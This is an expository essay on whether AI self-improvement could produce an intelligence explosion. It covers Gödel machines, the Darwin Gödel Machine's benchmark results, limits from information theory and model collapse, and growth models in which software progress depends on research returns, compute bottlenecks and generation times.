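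Each extra bit doubles the number of possible programs, so an extra line of 40 characters (320 bits) multiplies it by about $10^{96}$. Trying every possible line is infeasible, but programmers still write useful lines because they consider only a few likely ones. The average cost of an improvement therefore depends on the fraction of candidates that are better and the cost of evaluating each one. If one proposed change in 100 helps and each evaluation costs 1,000 dollars, an improvement costs 100,000 dollars on average. The cost falls if an AI gets better at proposing changes, and rises as the easy improvements run out.

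Reading a program's code can't always replace running it. By Rice's theorem, no general method can determine from any program's code whether its behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. To see why, we can insert an arbitrary calculation before a good program starts. The new program works only if the calculation finishes, and Turing proved that no general method can determine this for every calculation.

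The theorem is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because it covers all programs and unlimited running times, whereas a designer can write programs that are easy to analyse, or run a candidate for an hour and measure how well it does.

### Rewriting only after a proof

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a machine that changes its own software only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. It works as follows:

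1. The machine starts with any program for acting in the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the starting software, whatever is known about the environment, and the utility that the machine should maximise.
2. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the software, together with proofs about them.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular rewrite at a particular time gives higher expected utility than continuing to run the current software.
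4. When it finds one, it checks that the time for switching hasn't already passed, then runs the rewrite. The rewrite can replace any of the software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every such change is "globally optimal", even though the machine accepts the first rewrite that passes and a better one might turn up later. The current software includes the proof searcher, so the value of keeping it already includes whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose a rewrite is worth 110 units of utility and would end the search for good, while continuing the search is worth 120, even after the delay. Switching now is then worse than waiting, and the machine can't prove that it's better as long as its axioms are true.

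The theorem is narrower than its name suggests, because it only compares switching now with waiting for what this particular searcher could find from its axioms. The new software may still be far below the bounded optimum. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever improve, since a Gödel machine that never finds a proof keeps its original software forever.

Finding the first proof could take a very long time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher is a form of Levin search that runs short programs which write proofs, so it has the same enormous constant factor. The machine can reduce this factor by rewriting its searcher, but the original, slow searcher has to find the first rewrite. Some early proofs may be easy to find. Schmidhuber's example is a change that doubles the speed of part of the searcher, which is clearly worthwhile if the change takes a negligible part of the machine's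 lifetime to make.

Most useful changes to an AI are harder to prove anything about. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which might help one programming agent and confuse another, depending on how the underlying model was trained. A Gödel machine can use experimental results in its proofs, because one of its instructions turns the observed contents of its memory into a theorem. But to prove that a new version that solved more test problems will also earn more reward, it needs axioms about how future problems resemble the test problems. Nobody has reliable axioms of this kind for an AI that works in the real world.

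Gödel's incompleteness theorem adds a more basic limit, because any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber isn't worried by this, arguing that if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists, "humans cannot do much either". That doesn't follow, because engineers regularly adopt changes they have tested but can't prove to be improvements.

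### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proofs with tests. It improves a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent rewrites this code but not the model. The first agent had just two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.

In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. A second language model reads the records of that agent's failed attempts and proposes one general improvement. The agent then makes the change to a copy of its own code, and the system tests the copy on programming problems. Copies that can still edit code go into the archive, even if they score worse than their parents. Only about half of the copies in the main experiment met this requirement.

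The archive matters because a change that lowers the score may make a larger improvement possible later. The system therefore favours agents with high scores, but also agents with few working descendants. Its formula gives a weight of 0.10 to an agent that solves 50% of the problems and has four working descendants, and 0.12 to an agent that solves only 30% and has none. The system is therefore slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

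Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects, and Polyglot of exercises in several programming languages. They also tried three simpler versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive, always modifies the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
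| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%. Its SWE-bench score was close to the 51.0% that a leading open-source agent designed by people achieved on the same problems. The changes were ordinary software engineering. For example, the agent learned to edit part of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to try again if its first attempt changed only tests.

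The third row is the most informative about self-improvement. The first agent made all the changes, and the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. At most 11 points therefore came from agents getting better at modifying agents, which is the feedback an intelligence explosion needs. Even this difference is uncertain, because a score of 50% on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and because the full system cost about $22,000 to run, compared with about $10,000 for the version in the third row.

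The improvements carried over to some other models but not all. When the researchers ran the agents developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% with the first agent to 59.5% with the best one. With the agents developed on Polyglot, the same model's score rose only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

### What a test costs

The SWE-bench experiment took about two weeks, and testing one agent on 60 problems cost about 350 dollars. Such a test can detect only large improvements. If a change raises an agent's true success rate from 50% to 52%, chance would usually hide the difference, because the standard error on 60 problems is 6.5 points. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 2,500 attempts, which at the same price would cost almost 15,000 dollars for each change tested. Detecting an improvement half as large takes four times as many attempts.

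Small improvements therefore become expensive to confirm long before an agent reaches its bounded optimum. Testing with a smaller model reduces the cost to about 5 dollars for the same number of Polyglot problems. Choosing more carefully what to test also helps. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Its designers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system with exact ratings could do as well as a Gödel machine. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate the ratings by creating descendants and testing them.

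Later systems have scored higher. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on a set of 60 SWE-bench problems, and 78.3% for the Mendel Gödel Machine, which also scored 93.3% on Polyglot. The systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from better self-modification. Another successor, in *Hyperagents* (2026), can also rewrite the procedure it uses to generate improvements, though it keeps the archive.

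All these systems work mainly on the code around a model, but AI can also improve the model itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes a system called A-Evolve-Training that spent several weeks refining a model with 30 billion parameters. People set the goal and the range of methods it could try, but the system chose the data, started the training runs and decided which changes to keep without human involvement. The resulting model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 compared with 0.87 for the best human entry.

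### Can an agent predict better without new data?

Some sceptics argue that self-improvement must run out even if the search for better programs goes well. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence $I$ grows at a rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{O}{R}$$

where $O$ is the effort that goes into improvement and $R$ is "recalcitrance", the difficulty of improving further. If an AI works on itself, $O$ rises with $I$. With $O = I$ and $R$ fixed at 1, intelligence that starts at 1 reaches about 22,000 after ten units of time. But if $R$ also rises in proportion to $I$, the two cancel, and intelligence reaches only 11.

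To find out how $R$ behaves, Benthall looks at prediction, which almost every intelligent activity requires. He considers an agent that starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each hypothesis before it sees any evidence, and updates these probabilities as data arrive. It could predict better in four ways:

- It could calculate the updates more accurately, but no calculation is better than a perfect one.
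- It could calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with a better prior. Benthall rules this out, because an agent without new data has no good reason to change its prior.
- It could collect more informative data, but this depends on the outside world as well as on the agent.

Benthall concludes that an AI can't improve its predictions much by rewriting its own algorithm, and would mainly need better hardware and data. He admits that the argument isn't decisive.

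The first two limits are ceilings, and Benthall gives no estimate of how far below them an AI would start. The gap could be enormous, as it was for trial division before the square-root trick. The third limit applies to an ideal agent that has already considered every hypothesis, but a real agent may think of a better one tomorrow and find that the data it already has support it. Engineers do something similar when they invent a new type of neural network that predicts better after training on the same text.

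The fourth limit is the strongest, because some facts can't be worked out by thinking. An AI can't find out whether a drug is safe without waiting for a trial, for example. But much of the data needed for AI research comes from training models and measuring the results, which an AI can do itself if it has enough computers. For AI research, Benthall's argument is then about the supply of compute for experiments.

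### Was evolution just lucky?

Vanessa Kosoy's early LessWrong post *Computation complexity of AGI design* argues that designing a general intelligence may be intractable. Kosoy treats the task as a search for the program that scores highest on a measure of intelligence like Legg and Hutter's, and conjectures that the work grows exponentially with the program's length. The program could still run quickly once found, just as a password that is hard to guess can be quick to type.

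The obvious objection is that evolution produced human intelligence with limited resources. Kosoy replies that evolution may have been extraordinarily lucky. In an infinite universe, even an extremely improbable event happens somewhere, and only the places where intelligence evolved contain anyone to wonder about it. Perhaps the brain has a "hard" part that appeared by chance and an "easy" part that natural selection then improved. Engineers would then have to copy the hard part from the brain and could improve only the easy part. They might still get superhuman intelligence this way, but they would have less room to improve it.

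The reply about luck is a good reason not to infer too much from evolution's success. For instance, Yudkowsky's comparison of the evolutionary steps between human ancestors is weaker if those steps are typical only of planets where intelligence evolved. But the fact that evolution may have been lucky isn't evidence that it needed luck. Readers of the post pointed out that octopuses, dolphins and some birds are also fairly intelligent but aren't close relatives of humans, so any hard step would have to fit into a narrow range. Kosoy later called the post's treatment of this kind of reasoning "unforgivably oversimplified".

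Finding the best program may take exponential time even when finding a very good one doesn't, a weakness the conjecture shares with other arguments from complexity. Kosoy agreed with one reader that human-level AI could be feasible even if the work grows exponentially.

AI's progress since then also counts against the conjecture. In the discussion, Kosoy gave proving mathematical theorems as an example of the creative work that narrow AI failed at. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics, without anyone copying the circuits of a brain. A defender could answer that language models learn from human writing, and so copy the products of the hard part. That would save the idea that evolution was lucky, but it would no longer follow that engineers have to study the brain to benefit from that luck.

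### Learning from one's own output

A more recent argument concerns AI systems that train on text they have written themselves. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, show that this process has no built-in tendency towards improvement. Suppose a model produces outputs with probabilities $Q$, and a successor with probabilities $R$ learns to predict them. The successor's expected loss is

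$$H(Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, R)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the outputs are, and doesn't depend on the successor. The second measures how far $R$ is from $Q$, and is zero only when they are equal. The best successor is therefore an exact copy. If a model assigns a 70% probability to a coin landing heads, its ideal successor does too, even if the coin is fair.

Real training uses a limited number of samples, which makes matters worse. We can measure the diversity of a model's outputs by the chance that two of them differ. If each generation copies the frequencies in $N$ samples from the one before, this chance shrinks on average by a fraction $1/N$ per generation. With 1,000 samples, about 37% of the original diversity is left after 1,000 generations. Rare outputs disappear and don't return. Researchers call this kind of deterioration model collapse.

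A little outside data can prevent it. An earlier version of the argument, which Chen and colleagues cite, held that models must degenerate if the share of outside data shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues now correct this. In their simplest model, each generation mixes a fraction of real data with the previous generation's output, and ignores sampling error:

- If the fractions are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and it continues to shrink towards zero.
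- If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, about half of the original error remains forever.

The share of real data approaches zero in both cases, but the real data's total influence grows without limit only in the first. With sampling error, the number of samples also has to grow fast enough.

Outside information can come from rules and automatic checks as well as from text written by people. A chess program that trains only on its own games still gets new information from the rules, which determine who won. A programming agent can run its code, and a mathematical agent can send its proofs to a checker. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has worked best where such checks are reliable. They rank proof checkers first, followed by tests of running code, other models acting as judges, and the model's own confidence. In one experiment they describe, models criticised and revised their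 own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, but the models started making progress again after a single outside check in the third round.

### What the information limits leave open

The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that processing data can't increase the information it contains about the world. A machine with limited computation can still learn more by processing the data further, because it hasn't extracted all of that information. For example, an RSA public key already determines its two prime factors, so an AI that works them out gains no information in the theorem's sense, but it can now read messages encrypted with that key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore proposes a measure of what a learner with limited computation can get from data. By this measure, transforming existing data can create useful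 information.

Another theorem in the survey has a similar gap. It shows that a program can't enter a higher class of computability by modifying itself a finite number of times, so it can never solve problems that no ordinary computer could solve. The same restriction applies to every real computer and, as far as anyone knows, every brain. A slow chess program and a world champion belong to the same class, so the theorem doesn't rule out improvement from one to the other.

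Zenil and colleagues conclude that lasting self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", which means constructing explicit hypotheses, programs or designs and testing them. Their definition includes any neural network that does these things. For this reason, they describe the current Fable and Astra models as better candidates than pure language models, though still limited ones. Their argument is therefore a strong one against lasting self-improvement by an AI that only imitates itself, but it gives little reason to doubt that an AI that runs experiments could keep improving.

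An AI research system is hardest to keep open to correction when it has to decide which questions are worth asking. A test can show that a training method lowers the loss, but not that lowering the loss is still the right goal. Chen and colleagues report that twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic when judging the soundness of 1,099 research proposals. A-Evolve-Training did stop relying on its internal test scores when they rose without any improvement on an outside measure, but it could detect the problem only because it had that measure.

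### When self-modification makes an agent worse

An agent that modifies itself can also lose ability. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) prove that a small imperfection in an agent's choices can lead to an exponentially growing loss. Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and multiplies the value of a future reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, and the discounted rewards can total at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

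The agent is almost perfect. Judged from the first step, its plan is worth at most $\epsilon$ less than the best possible one. But a loss far in the future hardly counts from there, so the agent may accept a rewrite that is disastrous later. By step $t$, the expected loss in the value of its remaining future can be as large as

$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

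With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the possible loss grows about tenfold every 22 steps. It starts at 0.01, reaches 1 around step 45, and equals the maximum of 10 from step 67, when the agent may get no further reward. A more patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ could lose all further reward after a little over 900 steps. Without self-modification, an agent that stays within $\epsilon$ of the best choice in every situation never loses more than $\epsilon$, because it is still the same agent at step 67.

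This effect comes from imperfect choice, not from imperfect knowledge alone. Tětek and colleagues consider agents that have slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount factors but always choose the best action by their own standards. These agents make mistakes, but the bound on their losses is the same whether or not they can modify themselves.

The result also requires that the agent can replace its whole decision procedure at any time, without penalty or any direct effect on its rewards, and that nobody can correct it afterwards. The agent must also discount the future, while the people judging it care about how it performs later. The formula describes the worst case, and a typical agent might lose much less or deteriorate much more slowly.

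Practical systems can violate the condition that nobody corrects the agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version and keeps an archive of older ones it can return to. Without the archive, it made almost no progress on SWE-bench. But a test on today's problems can't detect a change that does harm only later, so an archive protects the system only if someone notices the harm while a good version is still available.

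## Can improvement speed itself up when computers are scarce?

Finding a better program for AI research takes work, but the better program then speeds up the search for the next one. Yudkowsky considers this the key issue in Good's argument and calls it "returns on cognitive reinvestment". If an AI works on improving its own thinking, each improvement may take less time than the last, or it may take more. Acceleration is hardest when the AI can't get more computers, because all its gains then have to come from software.

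### Ideas that get harder to find

The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, expects improvements to slow down. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that explosive growth would follow. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

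Computer chips are another of his examples. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in the industry fell by a factor of 18. Companies kept up the pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

The same figures show that returns can diminish and still be high enough for improvement to accelerate. In 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21.5 times. Research effort grew 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings, so each doubling of effort produced roughly five doublings of the transistor count. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, with a speed proportional to the number of transistors, their speed would have risen much faster than the difficulty of their work.

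Real chip designers also need factories, energy and materials, and Thorstad argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If one part of an algorithm takes a tenth of the running time and can't be sped up, improving the rest can never make the algorithm more than ten times faster. His examples of slow processes, such as building factories, would mostly slow an explosion that depends on new hardware. But having to run experiments on a limited number of computers also slows software research.

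Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but it would be odd to call computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in Elo rating. But the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the same progress is exponential if we measure a player's strength by the odds of winning. A growth model can avoid this ambiguity by measuring software by how much research it does per day on a given machine.

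### A model with fixed hardware

Suppose that AI does all the research and its hardware never changes. Let $S$ be the software level, meaning the amount of research the AI does per day relative to the start. Let $R$ be all the research that anyone has done so far, also relative to the start. The simplest model has two equations:

$$S = R^{\,r} \qquad\qquad \frac{dR}{dt} \propto S$$

The exponent $r$ is the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. In the other equation, better software does more research per day, which creates a feedback loop.

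To double $S$, the AI has to multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the one before, but the AI does this research twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{1/r - 1}$$

With $r = 2$, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before but only 0.71 times as long. With $r = 0.7$, it takes 2.69 times as much research and 1.35 times as long. The threshold is $r = 1$, where every doubling takes the same time.

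If $r$ is above 1, infinitely many doublings would take a finite amount of time. With $r = 2$, they would take only 3.41 times as long as the first doubling. That can't happen on a real machine, because no program can exceed the bounded optimum. We can model this ceiling by stopping the process after a certain number of doublings. The table compares a ceiling about 2 orders of magnitude above the starting point (7 doublings) with one about 12 orders of magnitude above it (40 doublings), which is Forethought's central estimate for software. The unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

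| $r$ | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 7 doublings | Time for 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 20 | 420,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 40 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 5.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.1 | 3.4 |

If the first doubling takes a year and $r = 2$, software becomes 100 times better in about three years and, if the ceiling allows, a trillion times better less than four months later. With $r = 0.7$, the hundredfold gain takes 20 years, and the trillionfold gain would take longer than humans have existed. In this model, the speed of an explosion depends on $r$, so a high ceiling doesn't help if $r$ is low. The ceiling, which is the bounded optimum, limits the size of an explosion but doesn't slow it until software reaches that limit.

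### Returns that fall near the ceiling

Good ideas would probably become scarcer as the AI approached the best possible program, so $r$ would fall before software stopped improving. Suppose $r$ falls linearly from 2 at the start to 0 at the ceiling, 40 doublings later.

The first 20 doublings then take 4.2 times as long as the first one alone, and the first 30, which make the software about a billion times better, take 5.9 times as long. The quickest doubling comes about halfway to the ceiling and takes 3% as long as the first. After that the doublings slow down. Numbers 31 to 35 together take about 450 times as long as the first, so the last few orders of magnitude are practically out of reach.

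If $r$ instead starts at 1.2 and falls to 0 in the same way, progress speeds up for only about six doublings, and the quickest takes just 18% less time than the first. Twenty doublings take 53 times as long as the first, compared with 4.2 times when $r$ starts at 2. If returns decline gradually, the distance to the ceiling affects how fast improvement happens as well as how far it can go, because a nearer ceiling makes $r$ fall below 1 sooner. An estimate of $r$ from today's research then gives only its starting value.

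### Estimates of r

If software efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $r$ from past AI research. Some of the best data came from computer vision, where efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of research input. They concluded that $r$ could well be above 1 when AI does all the research. Davidson and Houlden later used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the low end of that range, and 0.6 times as long at the high end.

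Davidson and Houlden also guessed that full automation would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster at first. This initial speedup matters even if $r$ is below 1. If software efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months. Suppose automation makes research eight times faster, so that the next doubling takes just under a month. With $r = 0.7$, each later doubling takes longer than the one before, but seven doublings still take only 19 months, compared with 53 months at the old pace. Davidson and Houlden put the chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

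These probabilities are only as reliable as the range for $r$. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns from rewards. Their estimates fall on both sides of 1, and they consider the data on research inputs and outputs very imperfect.

A simple calculation shows how much the data matter. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect several estimates of how fast software efficiency has grown. The staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold, so they assume that research input triples every year. Each estimate of efficiency growth then gives a different $r$:

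| Yearly growth in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Initial training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Initial training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Initial training | 1.0 |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 2.1 |

The values range from a clear slowdown to a rapid explosion, even before accounting for uncertainty about the research input. If the input had only doubled every year, a threefold efficiency gain would imply an $r$ of 1.6 instead of 1.0. We therefore can't tell from past data which side of the threshold AI research is on.

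All these figures also come from years when labs were buying more computers. If better software lets AI do more thinking but the number of computers for experiments stays the same, $r$ no longer describes the whole process.

### Researchers and experiments

The simple model counts all research as one quantity that grows in proportion to software efficiency. But a lab with a million AI researchers and no computers to test their ideas would make little progress. How little depends on whether thinking can replace experiments, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) explain in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

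They combine compute for experiments, $K$, and researchers, $L$, into a single quantity of research effort:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma) L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

$\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so more researchers could make up for a shortage of computers, for example by designing experiments more carefully. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and each is of limited use without the other. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$. The table shows how much research effort rises when researchers are added but compute stays the same, with a weight of one half on each input.

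| $\sigma$ | Effort with a million times as many researchers | Effort with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250,000 times | Unlimited |
| 1 | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
| 0.9 | 88 times | 512 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

If $\sigma$ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is $r > 1$, as in the simple model. If $\sigma$ is exactly 1 and researchers have a weight of one half, $r$ has to be above 2. If $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort can't rise beyond a fixed limit. Ideas would then have to become so much easier to find as software improves that a constant team of human researchers could cause an explosion without help from AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

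The row for 0.9 shows that a compute bottleneck can still allow a very large temporary acceleration. A lab whose research effort rose 88-fold would get through years of work in weeks, even though adding researchers could never raise that effort more than 512-fold. A compute bottleneck rules out a dramatic speed-up only if $\sigma$ is well below 1.

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a lab should buy more compute per employee, and a lot more if the two inputs are good substitutes. The percentage increase in compute per employee for each 1% rise in relative wages is an estimate of $\sigma$. From 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they got 2.58, which suggests that researchers and compute are strong substitutes.

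Then they counted experiments instead of compute. As AI models grow, a lab may have to run larger experiments to learn anything useful about them, so the same computers can run fewer. On this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without more experiments.

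The same data can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was relative to wages, and labs respond by using 100 times as much compute per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by two factors of ten while its relative price has fallen by one, so $\sigma$ is 2. Now suppose that a full-scale experiment also takes 1,000 times as much compute as before. An experiment is then 100 times more expensive relative to wages, and each researcher gets a tenth as many. Experiments per researcher have fallen by one factor of ten while their relative price has risen by two, so $\sigma$ is 0.5.

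The right way to count depends on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a lab can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that this ability to extrapolate stays constant, but an AI that improved it would ease the bottleneck without new computers.

Their data can't settle the matter. They had no figures for most labs' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-scale experiments constant, so they warn that the estimate of −0.10 could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect either value of $\sigma$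 if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed over the years.

A direct experiment would be more convincing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a lab randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get, then compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they could work with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

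Computers could also be a bottleneck because some algorithms work well only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an AI's capability is $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is the quality of its algorithms and $T$ is its training compute. If $T$ stays at 10, better algorithms raise capability until $A$ reaches 10, and then capability stays at 100. There is evidence that past progress in algorithms helped large models more than small ones. But labs may have looked for such algorithms because they expected to have more compute every year. An AI restricted to a fixed number of computers would have a reason to look for algorithms that don't need larger training runs.

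### How long one round takes

In the simple model, improvement is continuous. If $r = 2$ and the first doubling takes a year, the 40th takes 43 seconds, which is far too little time to train and test a new model. Ord therefore models improvement in separate rounds. He calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with populations and nuclear chain reactions. This ranges from seconds for rewriting the instructions around a model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a new way of making chips.

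In the continuous model, capability rises towards a vertical asymptote whenever $r$ is above 1, meaning that it would become infinite at a definite date. Ord shows that this is much harder to achieve in rounds. If round $n$ takes a time $T_n$ and adds $\Delta A_n$ to capability, there is a vertical asymptote exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n \ \text{is finite} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n \ \text{is infinite}$$

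Each round adds only a finite amount, so capability can become infinite by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. The time each round takes must therefore fall towards zero, and fast enough that the total stays finite. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on always add up to less than two years, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on eventually exceed any total. If every round takes at least some minimum time, even a second, capability cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are.

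An asymptote is a poor guide to how dramatic the growth would be, though. Two processes based on Ord's examples make this clear:

- The rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year and so on. Each multiplies capability $A$ by $2^A$. There is no asymptote, but capability that starts at 1 reaches 2,048 after 1.8 years. Three months later it is a number with 620 digits.
- Round $n$ takes $1/n^{1.01}$ years, only slightly less than before, and adds $1/n$ to capability. There is an asymptote, but it comes after about 100 years. In the first two years, capability rises only from 1 to about 3.

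Almost everyone would worry more about the process without the asymptote. Ord agrees that growth can be extremely fast without an asymptote. If the monthly growth rate rises by ten percentage points each month, from 10% to 20% to 30%, capability after $t$ months is about $e^{0.05t^2}$ times the original, which is about 1,300 times after one year and more than a trillion times after two. Ord also warns that automation could be dangerous even if it made AI research ten times faster with no further acceleration.

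A minimum generation time would have a more modest effect on the simple model. Suppose $r = 2$, the first doubling takes a year, and each round brings one doubling and takes at least a month. The first eight doublings still take 3.2 years. The other 32 take a month each, so all 40 take 5.9 years instead of 3.4, but the explosion's size is unchanged.

Ord thinks an explosion would probably go through several phases. At first, capability grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the research, each round of improvement gets shorter and growth accelerates. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, then levels off near a ceiling. Ord's ceiling could be the bounded optimum, but an explosion might also stop at the limits of neural networks or of the available training data.

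Nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a short period, because whether there is an asymptote depends on all later rounds, and growth that is weak at one stage can become stronger at another. Ord still counts a measured acceleration as some evidence for an explosion, but he would also track how quickly generation times are falling. He suggests that governments could require the leading labs to report generation times.

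### A loop with several links

In the simple model, doubling software efficiency always doubles the speed of research. That might be true if AI did all the work and had no bottlenecks, but people do much of the work today. Cunningham and colleagues replace this assumption with quantities researchers can measure. They ask when a self-sustaining acceleration would occur, meaning that AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or compute.

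Their framework follows one improvement around the loop. Better algorithms make a model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and research effort produces better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is the response of research effort to capability, and $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ is the response of capability to software efficiency. Because these elasticities multiply, a very small one can stop the acceleration, however large the others are.

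Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. Doubling software efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They take $r$ to be 1, so the acceleration sustains itself only if those 4.5 points at least double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

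The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. Even if that is true, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the gain, and that it would be smaller for research as a whole because labour is only one input.

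The conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends heavily on setting $r$ to 1. At 9% per point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by a little under 50%, which is enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if $r$ is above about 1.8. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and research input threefold, $r$ is 2.1 and the condition already holds. But if AI has only doubled the engineers' productivity, the gain is about 4% per point and $r$ would have to exceed 3.6. The 9% figure is an average since early 2025, and the latest models probably add more per point than the earlier ones did.

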